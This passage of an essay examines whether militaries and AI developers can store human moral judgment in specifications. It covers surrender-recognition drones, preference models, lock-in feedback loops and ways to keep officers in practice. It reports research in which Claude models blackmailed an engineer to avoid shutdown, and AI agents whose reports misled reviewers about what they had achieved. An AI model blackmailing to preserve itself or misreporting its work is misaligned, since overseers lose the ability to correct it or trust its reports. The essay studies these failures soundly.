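Another reply is that a specification can be good enough without being complete. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* sets the standard at doing better than the average human soldier, and cites the same Army survey from Iraq that Arkin used. The incompleteness of rules is then no objection in itself, because people also make mistakes. Here is how this could work out, with invented error rates:

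| | Familiar cases | New kinds of case | Overall, if 1% are new | Overall, if 15% are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 5% | 30% | 5.3% | 8.8% |
| Machine | 2% | 60% | 2.6% | 10.7% |

The machine is twice as bad as the soldiers in new kinds of case, as the philosophers predict, but it does better overall as long as fewer than about 9% of cases are new. So McDowell could be right about rules and the army could still be right to use the machine. Whether it is depends on how often new kinds of case arise, which will change as the enemy adapts. Also, if one drone misreads a new gesture, every other drone with the same software probably will too, whereas another soldier might read it correctly.

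Soldiers have a mixed record in new cases. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers waved white cloths at a small American drone that was finding targets for a battleship, and American forces took them prisoner. In February 2007, an Apache helicopter crew in Iraq reported that two men wanted to surrender. The crew killed them after a lawyer advised, according to a military log published by WikiLeaks, that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets.

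### Verdicts, reasons and knowing when both have run out

"Storing judgment" can mean at least three things. An army might keep its officers' verdicts on past cases, keep the reasons for those verdicts, or try to keep the officers' ability to recognize when neither the verdicts nor the reasons apply to a new case.

Suppose an army trains its drones on 5,000 encounters with soldiers in trenches. Officers have labeled each one. Men who raised empty hands or waved something white were surrendering, and most of the men who threw something were throwing grenades.

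One January a conscript hears a drone above him. He wants to give up, but his own sergeant shoots anyone who raises his hands. So he pushes his rifle out of the trench and throws his boots onto the snow where the drone can see them, since a barefoot man at fifteen below zero isn't going to run or fight for long.

If the drone has only the verdicts, it will probably kill him, because the closest matches in its training data are men throwing things. Another 5,000 encounters would help only if at least one involved boots and somebody had labeled it correctly.

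Storing the reasons works much better. Suppose the army also recorded that it spares people who surrender because someone who clearly shows he has given up, and does nothing hostile, is no longer taking part in the fight. Raised hands matter only because they show this. A system that can reason from that explanation, as a language model can, might work out that a man who disarms and cripples himself in front of an armed drone is giving up. It still has to judge whether he has shown it clearly, but it has a fair chance of getting the right answer in a case nobody foresaw.

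The conscript's surrender raises a further problem because the drone cannot capture him. The nearest friendly patrol is eight kilometers away, and the drone's battery will last eleven more minutes. The officers whose reasons the army stored were used to soldiers who could capture anyone who gave up and keep him out of the fight by guarding him. If the drone flies away, this man may have to fight again tomorrow. A literal reader of the stored reasons could conclude that nobody can surrender to a machine that cannot take prisoners, which is roughly what the lawyer concluded about the Apache.

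A wise officer would notice that the reasons were made for situations with a captor, and that there isn't one here. Noticing this is different from applying the reasons better than the literal reader does. She might hold fire and ask whether a second drone could lead the man across the line after dark. She might also tell headquarters that it needs a new rule, because other men will try this.

Designers can store a rough substitute for this ability by programming the drone to hold fire and call a person whenever a case is unlike its training data. That would save some lives, but software usually measures how unfamiliar a case *looks*. A man throwing a dark object out of a trench looks familiar, and the image doesn't show what is new about his case, which is that no one can take him prisoner. The drone might also call about a soldier in a new pattern of camouflage, although he raises no new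 moral question. Officers who received fifty such calls could easily start approving them without looking.

A language model with a map, the battery reading and the stored reasons could plausibly detect the missing captor too, and the philosophers' arguments don't rule this out. But the case matters because existing verdicts don't cover it, so designers can't use those verdicts to confirm that the model can do this.

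### Who could tell whether it still fits

Suppose the army solves all this, adds the boots to its list of surrender signals, and works out how to lead people across the line. By April the snow has melted and soldiers put their wet boots out to dry, so the drones spare men who are only resting. Some fighters have begun to pack boots with explosives. The sergeants have also learned the signal, so men who want to surrender now turn their jackets inside out instead.

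Every drone is still following its specification. Filler describes a simpler case of the same problem, in which an algorithm learns in cities that certain behavior is hostile, then flags farmers for the same behavior in the countryside, where it is ordinary. The software works as designed, so checking it against the design finds nothing wrong. In the trenches, the men with inside-out jackets are dead, and the records probably list them as fighters. Explosions would soon reveal the booby-trapped boots, but the jackets could go unnoticed for months.

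Somebody can find this out only by suspecting that the signal has changed and then investigating, perhaps by interviewing prisoners. That person needs to know why the boots were on the list. An operator who knows only that boots mean surrender will not think to ask what soldiers do once their sergeants recognize the signal.

Perhaps the machine could identify new behavior that needs explaining. This is a serious possibility because software can monitor every trench at once, process every prisoner interview, and detect within a day that people have started wearing their jackets inside out. Its monitoring also doesn't become less careful with routine, and it doesn't move to another post after two years.

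Some evidence is encouraging. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had eight newer models list the relevant features of 1,000 short moral cases, with and without distractions such as an emotional story, irrelevant details or an unrelated earlier conversation. They then scored how similar in meaning each model's two lists for a case were, with 1 as a perfect match. These scores averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, for lists from entirely unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed but had little effect on the content. A much smaller and older model scored far lower, so the measure can detect failure.

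This result is more optimistic than the one from 2025, but it shows that the models ignore details that shouldn't matter. Checking whether a specification still fits requires nearly the opposite skill, noticing when a detail that never mattered before starts to matter. A model that always ignored clothing would do very well on the test and miss the jackets. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could also score perfectly by giving the same generic answer every time, and that reasoning about written cases is not the same as competence in practice.

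*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) is more skeptical. It reserves moral competence in the strong sense for agents capable of responsibility and concern for others, and denies that current language models have it. That lack could matter a great deal for whether a machine should make the decision to kill, but it matters less for checking a specification, since a system that cares about nobody could still correctly report that the jackets mean surrender.

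The more practical difficulty is knowing whether the machine's checks are good. Kilov and colleagues avoided using one model to grade another because the grader would need the ability they were trying to measure, and they compare this to having students mark each other's homework. Two models trained on the same 5,000 encounters may well share a blind spot about clothing. Officers who trained at the same school can share blind spots too, but an army that relies on both officers and models has a better chance of one noticing what the other missed.

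An army could test whether a model can notice when a rule has stopped fitting the circumstances. It could collect past cases of this that the model had never read about, and give the model only the information available a month before anyone noticed the problem. Experienced officers would review the same files. Testers would count how often the model and the officers identified the problem in time, and how often they raised false alarms. If the model did clearly better than the officers, that would be a strong reason to let it do much of the checking.

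Someone would still have to decide which alarms were right. The testers could check many of them against the facts, since prisoners can explain the jackets and engineers can open the boots. But facts can't settle whether a man may surrender to a drone that can't capture him, or how much risk an army should accept to let him. To grade the model's answers to such questions, the testers would need people whose judgment they had reason to trust, so the army would have to run the test while it still had such people.

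## The same dependence in specifying the values of AI systems generally

Developers of general AI assistants, such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a problem like the army's. People ask these systems how to divide an inheritance, whether to report a colleague, and what to say to a dying parent. Developers can't check the answers on a test range, so they have to find people who can tell a good answer from a bad one.

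### Where an assistant gets its values

The best-known method is to have people compare answers. A rater reads two replies to the same question and picks the better one. A second model, called a *preference model*, learns to predict these choices by giving every reply a score. If two replies score a and b, the predicted chance that a rater will prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

so a reply that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the assistant to write replies that score well. This procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

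A woman might ask an AI system how to tell her father that he has weeks to live. One reply is long and gentle and suggests waiting until he asks. The other suggests telling him this week and finding out whom he wants to see. Many raters would choose the first because it sounds kinder. A hospice nurse might choose the second because she has watched families wait until the father was too confused to say goodbye. The data would include her choice but not her reason for it.

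For specialized subjects, companies hire people like the nurse as graders. The companies may also ask these experts to write a marking scheme, with items such as "explains what the last days are usually like," which a model can apply to thousands of replies. The experts are also the people who can tell whether the model applies the scheme sensibly.

Developers also write down how they want their models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, first published its Model Spec in 2024 and intends it mainly for human readers. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, and public feedback has led to many changes. OpenAI expects to need the document even when models are much smarter, because "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. Proportionality, on which the officers disagreed, is a good example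 of such a tradeoff.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on explaining reasons and cultivating judgment, though it keeps a few flat prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. Lawfare calls the document Aristotelian, and like Aristotle's ethics, it reflects doubt that rules can cover every case. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback on it, so AI judgment already has some influence on the principles.

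AI plays a much larger part in turning those principles into training data. Claude writes conversations in which the constitution might matter, writes replies that fit it, and ranks replies. One sentence about honesty in the constitution can therefore shape more examples than any expert could read. People still choose the principles and the tests, and they decide whether a surprising result is a fault.

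### How errors could lose their outside check

In the hospice example fifteen years later, the nurses have used an assistant since their first day of training, and it has always advised waiting until the patient asks. When the developer hires some of them as graders, they mark that advice as good. The specialists who comment on the written principles learned from the same assistant, and the models that rank replies were trained on the nurses' marks. All of these judgments agree, and families continue to miss the chance to say goodbye.

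Even when AI takes part in every one of these steps, an error still has an outside check if somebody who didn't get their view from the model judges the reply, or if the result exposes the mistake. Faulty code will crash no matter who approved it. But a family that missed a goodbye is unlikely to report it to a software company, and may not know that anyone does it differently. So the worry is mainly about judgments whose results nobody measures, in fields where people have stopped forming their own opinions.

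Unlike model collapse, this could happen even if the developer carefully removed all machine-written text, because the nurses' marks really are human judgments.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar "trust trap" for individual users. An assistant that closely matches a person's preferences wins their trust, and that trust then ties them to the preferences the assistant learned in the past. The paper points out that human control requires both the power to override an AI and the ability to notice when to do so. A company could maintain a working off switch while its staff slowly lost the ability to notice when to use it.

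### The lock-in hypothesis

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop could leave a population confident in something false. In its mathematical model, a group of people and one AI try to estimate a number. Each person keeps taking imperfect measurements and also consults the AI, which combines everyone's estimates. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates. They therefore count the same evidence twice, become more confident, and pass that confidence back to the AI.

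Let N be the number of participants, including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each person and λ₂ each person's trust in the AI. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group fails to reach the truth if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The quantity on the left is the factor by which a belief's weight changes each time it goes from people to the AI and back. After 50 trips, a belief has about half a percent of its original weight if the factor is 0.9, and 117 times its original weight if it is 1.1. New measurements arrive at a steady rate while confidence in the early evidence compounds, so the early evidence ends up outweighing them.

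A hundred people and one AI pass the threshold if both kinds of trust are above 0.1, where 1 means giving the other's view as much weight as one's own. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger, so the threshold may be harder to reach than it seems. The proof also shows only that the group misses the exact truth, possibly by a small amount. The people in the model never talk to one another or discover the double counting.

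The researchers then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, each playing a person with an opinion taken from a Reddit debate forum. Another copy played an expert authority whose views came from the group. On all four topics, the opinions moved toward one extreme over 200 rounds. This shows that the loop can run in ordinary language as well as in equations. The simulation is poor evidence about people, since the researchers instructed the agents to consult the authority and told them how much to trust it.

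The most interesting test uses WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models over a year. It measured how varied the ideas about morality, politics or religion in users' messages were. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend also turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version replaced an old one. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

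The updates probably changed what people wrote, but it is much less certain that the feedback loop was the cause, because a new version differs from the old one in many ways and people may use it for different work. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred, and want randomized experiments.

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), a later experiment, tested one part of the loop by having 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked a dilemma over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, and the rest read a fixed, AI-written list of considerations. The researchers had told the models not to recommend anything or promote any values. Even so, people who had talked to any of the three put more weight on personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. By the next task,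 which they did without AI, the difference had almost disappeared. The participants' values and advice did not become detectably more alike.

This is mostly reassuring about lock-in, though nobody knows what happens after years of daily use. It is less reassuring about ratings, because a rater usually judges a reply right after reading it, when the shift is strongest. Even an effect that fades within the hour could therefore get into the training data. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a bot designed to change people's moral judgments had effects for two weeks, while neutral chats had none.

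The loop may not make everyone agree. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) concerns models that diverge because their users differ politically. People who compared several models might notice errors where the models disagreed. But according to Qiu and colleagues, fitting each model to its own users only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. No experiment seems to have followed the whole loop, from a model to its users, into the next model's training and back to the users.

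### Whether good training carries over

Developers would need fewer new human judgments if an assistant could apply what it had learned to situations nobody foresaw. *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI as calling this kind of generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment.

The best evidence that it can work comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 similar situations in which an AI behaved properly, but this reduced the model's rate of misbehavior in the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

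They then tried examples in which a user had a dilemma and the AI, which faced no temptation itself, gave thoughtful advice. These examples worked as well as the best version of the first method with about a twenty-eighth as much text, and the model also did better in a broader audit. The two methods differ much as storing officers' verdicts on surrender differs from storing their reasons.

The experiment also counts against a simple version of the worry about AI judgment. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models with the problem, wrote the advice, then compared each conversation with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote its answer. Without that last step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time instead of about 1%. So a model can help correct its own fault, at least when it has a sound text to check against, which makes the quality of the text very important. Li, Wichers and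 colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical later training could adopt different values depending on which written principles they were trained on first.

But blackmail is a morally easy case, since hardly anyone would defend it. The experiments show that a model can extend reasons to new cases when people agree on the answer, but not whether it can do so in cases like the hospice question, where kind and thoughtful people disagree.

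Other results are less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested the effects of training on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AIs, using a different model and different texts. The effects tended to vanish after the model learned to reason, and which documents the model had read made little difference in realistic tests. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's own interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly." Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts.

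Lindsey's statement deserves more weight as a description of the usual case because it reflects work on newer models and isn't about one successful method. It is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that the obvious method generalized poorly and warned that their tests could miss harmful behavior. For now, a developer who trains a model on good reasons still needs people to find where the training failed.

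### AI that helps people judge

AI can also strengthen the human check. In 2022, OpenAI trained a model to criticize summaries, and people who read its criticisms found flaws they would otherwise have missed. This works because confirming an error is often easier than finding one. A nurse who had never thought about the risk of waiting might recognize it at once if a model mentioned it.

AI can take over some of the research as well. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten faults, including deception and flattery. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. This is strong evidence that experts aren't always needed to fix a fault. But the experiments used a benchmark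 to test each fix, so people had already defined what counts as deception. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose faults that could be tested this way partly because AI mistakes are more dangerous on tasks where only fallible human judgment can catch them.

AI reviewers are less dependable on open-ended work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that an AI told to be critical gives a reasonable picture of fairly simple work. But AI agents' reports sometimes convinced reviewers that the agents had achieved something they hadn't, occasionally even when the reviewer had instructions to look for that exact kind of cheating.

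### How far the comparison with war goes

General AI systems cover so many subjects that a single comparison with war would be misleading. Everyday advice, for example, is nearly the opposite case from the supervision of AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

| | Using force | Everyday advice | Supervising AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do people make the decision? | Often on a few staffs, seldom elsewhere | Daily, in families and at work | Often, but in few workplaces |
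| How visible are errors? | Wrongful killings may go unrecorded | Users notice rudeness, but developers rarely learn how advice turned out | An agent's report may hide them |
| How many people still practice? | Few, and fewer if software takes over | Nearly every adult | Few, and AI is starting to do the work |
| How quickly does the task change? | Within days, if the enemy adapts | Slowly, for most questions | With each generation of models |

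The analogy is weakest for everyday advice. An army could retire its last experienced targeting officer, but people will go on keeping promises and arguing with their families whatever software they use. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) says that no document can anticipate every value that might come up in millions of conversations a day. But most of those conversations are with someone who knows a good deal about the situation and can ignore the advice, while people under a drone can't ignore what it does.

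The danger is also different. Officers lose judgment when software makes their decisions for them, whereas users of an assistant keep making decisions but may do so with its help. These users get plenty of practice but might lose their independence from the system whose values their opinions will shape. Counting how many people still make a certain kind of decision would therefore help an army detect its problem, but would be nearly useless for detecting this loss of independence.

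An assistant can also often respond to disagreement by explaining two reasonable views and leaving the choice to the user, whereas a weapon has to act on one threshold for civilian harm. A developer would be making a mistake by training the assistant to give a single answer about when to tell a dying father, even if the nurse agreed with that answer.

Supervising AI agents is much more like war. Kutasov and colleagues blame the blackmail largely on training that consisted mostly of conversations. That training was enough while people mainly chatted with the models, but it failed once the models could use tools and act on their own, much as a rule written for one valley can fail in the next. The few people who understand the new situation have to keep learning as it changes, and they have less information to work from. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude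 models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a supervisor who reads the written reasoning may see less of how the model reached its answer.

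## Ways to keep the judgment in practice

Officers who hand targeting over to software will stay in practice only if their army arranges it, because the targeting gets done whether or not they practice. Nobody appears to have tested whether any such arrangement preserves soldiers' moral judgment. The best evidence comes from pilots and from doctors who read mammograms.

### Vallor's proposals

Vallor's preferred remedy is to automate only the decisions that people consistently get badly wrong, with intolerable results. Shooting down missiles would qualify, since no crew can weigh evidence in a few seconds, but people would still choose which buildings to bomb next week, as long as a competent staff has time to study them.

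Leaving these decisions to officers would probably keep their judgment in practice better than any other option, because they would keep making large numbers of real decisions. It would also lead to the most mistakes if the software were more accurate than the officers. Suppose officers wrongly approve 5% of targets and software wrongly approves 2%. The officers' judgment would still be reasonably good, but relying on it would mean 30 more wrong approvals for every 1,000 targets.

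The rule could also weaken over time, because officers who no longer practice judging vehicles may get worse at judging buildings, which would then qualify for automation too. To guard against this, an army could test its officers before it automates anything and consider retraining them if their scores later drop.

Vallor would also use machines to point out morally important features of a battlefield, or to give soldiers feedback on their habits. Software might show an officer that she underestimated the number of people indoors in 14 of her last 20 night strikes, a pattern she would struggle to find alone. Having the software point out features before a strike is riskier, because noticing a painted sports field is part of the skill. It would be better for her to write down what she sees before the software points anything out, though this takes longer. Feedback on whether the harm was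 excessive would only teach her the threshold that the designers chose.

Feedback may matter as much as practice. *Cognitive skill degradation* (Volz, 2018) describes an experiment in which students learned to plan flights with a hand-operated calculator, then took five tests over nine weeks. One group always worked by hand, another alternated between the calculator and a tablet, and a third used the tablet for the three middle tests. Forty-six students finished. On the last test, which everyone did by hand, the groups averaged 50%, 47% and 37%. These final scores did not differ significantly, although the third group had fallen significantly further than the first. But even the students who always worked by hand had dropped from 73% to 50%. Volz suggests they may have declined because nobody told them which answers were wrong.

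### Deciding a sample of cases without the machine

A unit can set aside a random sample of its cases for independent judgment. After an officer records her decision, someone compares it with the software's answer and investigates any disagreement.

The sample has to include cases in which the software found nothing to attack. Otherwise the officer knows that the software flagged a possible target in every file. She also needs the original evidence, because the software has already selected what goes into the files it assembles. The unit also has to check what was really there in some of the cases where she and the software agree, because both can make the same mistake.

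Suppose a unit with 20 officers makes 2,000 machine-assisted assessments a year and samples 5% of them for practice. That gives 100 cases a year, or five per officer. If it takes about 60 decisions to become good at this work, a newcomer would need 12 years.

Five cases a year could keep officers in the habit of forming an opinion before seeing an answer. The unit could discuss two cases a week, so officers heard one another's reasoning, and it would gain 100 labels a year that the software had not influenced. But the sample could not make newcomers good judges, and it is far too small to detect a modest rise in the machine's error rate.

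It would be especially poor practice for rare cases. Say 1% of the assessments, or 20 a year, involve a school or clinic inside an old military compound. Each has a 95% chance of being left out, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

On average the sample would contain one such case a year, and each officer would see one every 20 years.

The unit can get more practice from the same 100 cases by changing who decides them. The hours below assume one hour per decision.

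| Who decides the 100 cases | Cases per officer | Total hours | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer per case, all 20 taking part | 5 | 100 | Everyone keeps the habit |
| Two officers per case, all 20 taking part | 10 | 200 | Shows some disagreements |
| One officer per case, only five taking part | 20 | 100 | Keeps a few people in fair practice |
| All 20 officers decide every case | 100 | 2,000 | Shows how far the whole staff disagrees |

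The last arrangement would take about one officer's working year, which a staff of 20 can spare if the work matters. A unit that mainly needs a few people who can check the machine might choose the group of five and give up on keeping the other 15 in practice.

### What airlines have learned about practice

Airlines face a similar problem, because autopilots do most of the flying. *Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the FAA, the American aviation regulator, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand, sometimes for a whole departure or arrival. It also advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them. A 5% sample is a quota of this kind, and no such evidence supports it.

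The FAA would instead let captains judge when conditions are suitable for practice, but leaving this to individuals has its own problems. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) reports, from a survey of just over 20 airlines, that less experienced pilots tend to practice least. Pilots also avoid flying by hand because they fear that any deviation will show up in the airline's flight data, and many airlines discourage or forbid it on passenger flights.

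If an officer's disagreements with the software go into her personnel file, she has a reason to write down whatever she thinks the software would say. It would therefore be wise to assign practice cases instead of asking for volunteers, and to keep the results from promotion boards. Someone still has to score the cases, because people are poor judges of their own skill. Gillen (2010) had 30 airline pilots fly five basic maneuvers without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every maneuver was below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

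### Simulation and closed cases

A simulator can present as many rare cases as trainers write, and it may be the only way to practice some tasks. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on how people retain skills, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real in their careers. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, recommends building ethical dilemmas that involve AI decision systems into military exercises, but does not test the idea.

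Vallor doubts that simulations have the richness or the "moral gravity" to produce real virtue. More detailed scenarios could add richness, but trainees will still know that nobody is going to die. The screen itself may not be the problem, since Alexander cites a study in which drone pilots, who saw their targets only on screens, had about the same rate of mental health diagnoses as pilots of crewed aircraft. Drone pilots presumably feel the weight of what they do because they know their targets are real people.

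How much the absence of real danger matters in training probably depends on the skill. A trainee can learn to tell irrigation pipes from a rocket launcher without anyone being in danger. Deciding how much risk a patrol should accept to spare a stranger is harder to learn this way, because it is easy to accept a risk that nobody will actually face.

Simulations can also become too familiar. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they sometimes practiced with puzzling instrument readings handled three surprise failures no better than the other pilots. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse only a few well-known failures. If the suspicious building in every exercise turns out to be a school, officers will learn to expect a school instead of judging the evidence.

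Real cases that are already closed avoid some of these problems, and breast screening has used them for decades. Screening finds only about 8 to 15 cancers per 1,000 women, and audits of a reader's work can take several years, according to *Look how far we have come*. Britain therefore requires everyone who reads screening mammograms to take part in a scheme called PERFORMS, which twice a year offers them 60 cases with known answers, including many difficult cancers. Each reader is offered 120 cases a year, compared with five for each officer in the example.

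Readers' scores on these tests are related to how they perform in real screening. Chen, James and colleagues (2019), in *British Society of Breast Radiology*, compared 447 readers' test results with three years of their screening records. Readers who found many cancers in screening scored higher than those who found few cancers and recalled many healthy women. Practice can also correct a particular fault. Chen, James and colleagues (2023), in *Symposium Mammographicum 2023*, describe an extra set of cases meant to reduce unnecessary recalls. The 317 readers who took it correctly cleared 83.3% of healthy women on the test before it and 88.0% on the test after it. This is only modest evidence that the training worked, because the reported results don't include a comparison with readers who skipped the extra set or the number of cancers missed.

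It is less clear how much test sets improve real screening. Qenam, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Test‐set results can predict participants' development in breast‐screen cancer detection*, followed 41 Australian readers for two years before and two years after the year of their first test set. Cancer detection rose for 28 and fell for 13, and the overall change was not statistically significant. Earlier studies by the same team had found gains, but only among readers who also read at least 2,000 real mammograms a year. For armies, this suggests that closed cases may work well as a supplement to real decisions but poorly as a replacement for them.

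A targeting archive would also have no confirmed answers about whether the expected harm was excessive. Trainees could instead compare their answers with those of several experienced officers and see where the officers disagreed.

### Recording reasons as well as verdicts

A useful archive has to include the reasoning behind each decision to approve or reject a strike. Before learning the outcome, the officer could record which facts she relied on, what she did not know, and what would have changed her mind. If she rejected a strike because two children's bicycles were leaning against the wall, a trainee ten years later can learn to look for similar details. An investigator can also check whether she made the right decision for the wrong reason.

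Breast screening has a simple version of this. The Australian test sets ask readers to mark the location of each suspected cancer, and the software scores the location separately from the verdict. This catches readers who call the right patient back because of a harmless spot. In Qenam and colleagues' study, the readers whose real detection rates later rose had a median location score of 79%, compared with 61% for the others. This suggests that the verdict alone leaves out something useful, though it does not show that marking locations made anyone better.

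Recording reasons for all 2,000 assessments would take about 333 hours a year at ten minutes per case. Fully recording only the 100 sampled cases would take about 17 hours, and the unit could also record its refusals and its disagreements with the machine. The bigger danger is that officers will write for a future investigator. If they always write "target positively identified, harm not excessive", the records will have no training value. Officers will also leave out cues they cannot put into words, so someone trained in elicitation should interview them about a few of the cases.

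### Rotating officers through design and review

An army could rotate officers between posts where they decide on strikes and posts where they write or review software specifications. Designers would then hear how the war is currently being fought, and officers would return to their units knowing how the software tends to fail.

The closest evidence again comes from pilots. *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did. It recommended that long-haul crews also fly other types of aircraft or move to short-haul routes more often, but did not test whether this helped. The finding on recent practice suggests that an officer's last two years may matter more than the previous twenty, at least for skills that need regular practice.

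Rotation takes experienced people away from operations and can hurt their careers if promotion boards prefer command posts. It is also slow. With two design posts, each held for two years, a 20-officer unit would need 20 years to send everyone through. Rotation would fail most seriously if officers in the operational posts were later only approving the machine's proposals. It would then spread experience with the software without giving anyone more practice at judging.

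### Expiry dates

A specification with an expiry date loses its authority when it expires unless people rebuild it. They would collect new independent decisions, question officers who had served recently, and set the thresholds again before looking at the old ones. Then they would compare the new version with the old and investigate the differences. This would expose outdated rules and give a new group practice at writing a specification while some of the previous authors were still available to correct them.

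Different parts could expire at different times. Rules of engagement might need rebuilding for every mission and damage thresholds every two years, while a ban on attacking hospitals could last much longer. Alexander proposes regular pauses in policymaking before, during and after a system's deployment. This is milder than expiry because the system can stay in use even if a pause produces nothing.

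An expiry date can make officials reissue a policy without making them reconsider its hardest part. The first American directive on autonomous weapons was due to expire after ten years, as Vallor noted in 2013. The Pentagon replaced it about two months after that deadline, but the new version left the required level of human judgment as vague as before.

Rebuilding the specification is expensive, and a new team may drop an odd-looking exception that someone added after a terrible mistake. Records of the reasons for such exceptions would help prevent this. If the old specification expires during a war, commanders would also be under pressure to extend it, so an army should decide beforehand what its units may do if the new one is late.

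### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

The main objection to keeping officers in practice this way is that it may kill people. At the error rates in the invented example, officers whose decisions were final in the 100 sampled cases would wrongly approve about five strikes a year where the software would have wrongly approved two, so about three more strikes a year would hit the wrong people.

Aviation regulators face a milder version of this problem. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), the European regulator EASA supports manual flying but is more cautious than the FAA about practice on passenger flights. It wants airlines to set the conditions for this practice carefully and to monitor flight data so that they can weigh the benefits against the drawbacks.

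One reply is that practice might prevent more mistakes than it causes. The software would make about 38 wrong approvals in the other 1,900 cases, and if practice helped the staff prevent three of them, that would offset the three wrong strikes it causes. This is quite possible, but nobody has shown it. It is also a poor answer to the families of the victims of the strikes that practice causes, because the victims never agreed to take part in an officer's training.

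An officer can practice judging strikes without her decision controlling the outcome. She can decide a live case independently while the normal process continues, or work on a closed case from last year. Neither adds a wrong strike, and the main drawback is the staff time they take. If she objects to a live strike in time, her commander could delay it while someone investigates. If the rules let her decision stop a strike but never start one, practice could even save civilians, although some delays would let real targets escape and attack someone else.

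This answers most of the objection, but it brings back Vallor's worry about moral gravity. An officer who knows that her answer will change nothing may take less care. The mammography studies also suggest that practice cases help most when people do plenty of real work as well. Giving her the power to stop a strike lets her answer have some effect without letting her cause a new mistake.

If that turns out to be too little, the army could let officers make the final decision when a mistake would be easiest to undo. The FAA wants captains to consider weather, traffic and workload before they fly by hand, and a commander could choose these decisions with similar care. For example, an officer could decide without the machine whether to watch a compound for another hour when the people inside are not threatening anyone and a second drone can take over. She would be making a real decision, and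 if she chose badly, the unit would usually lose only an hour.
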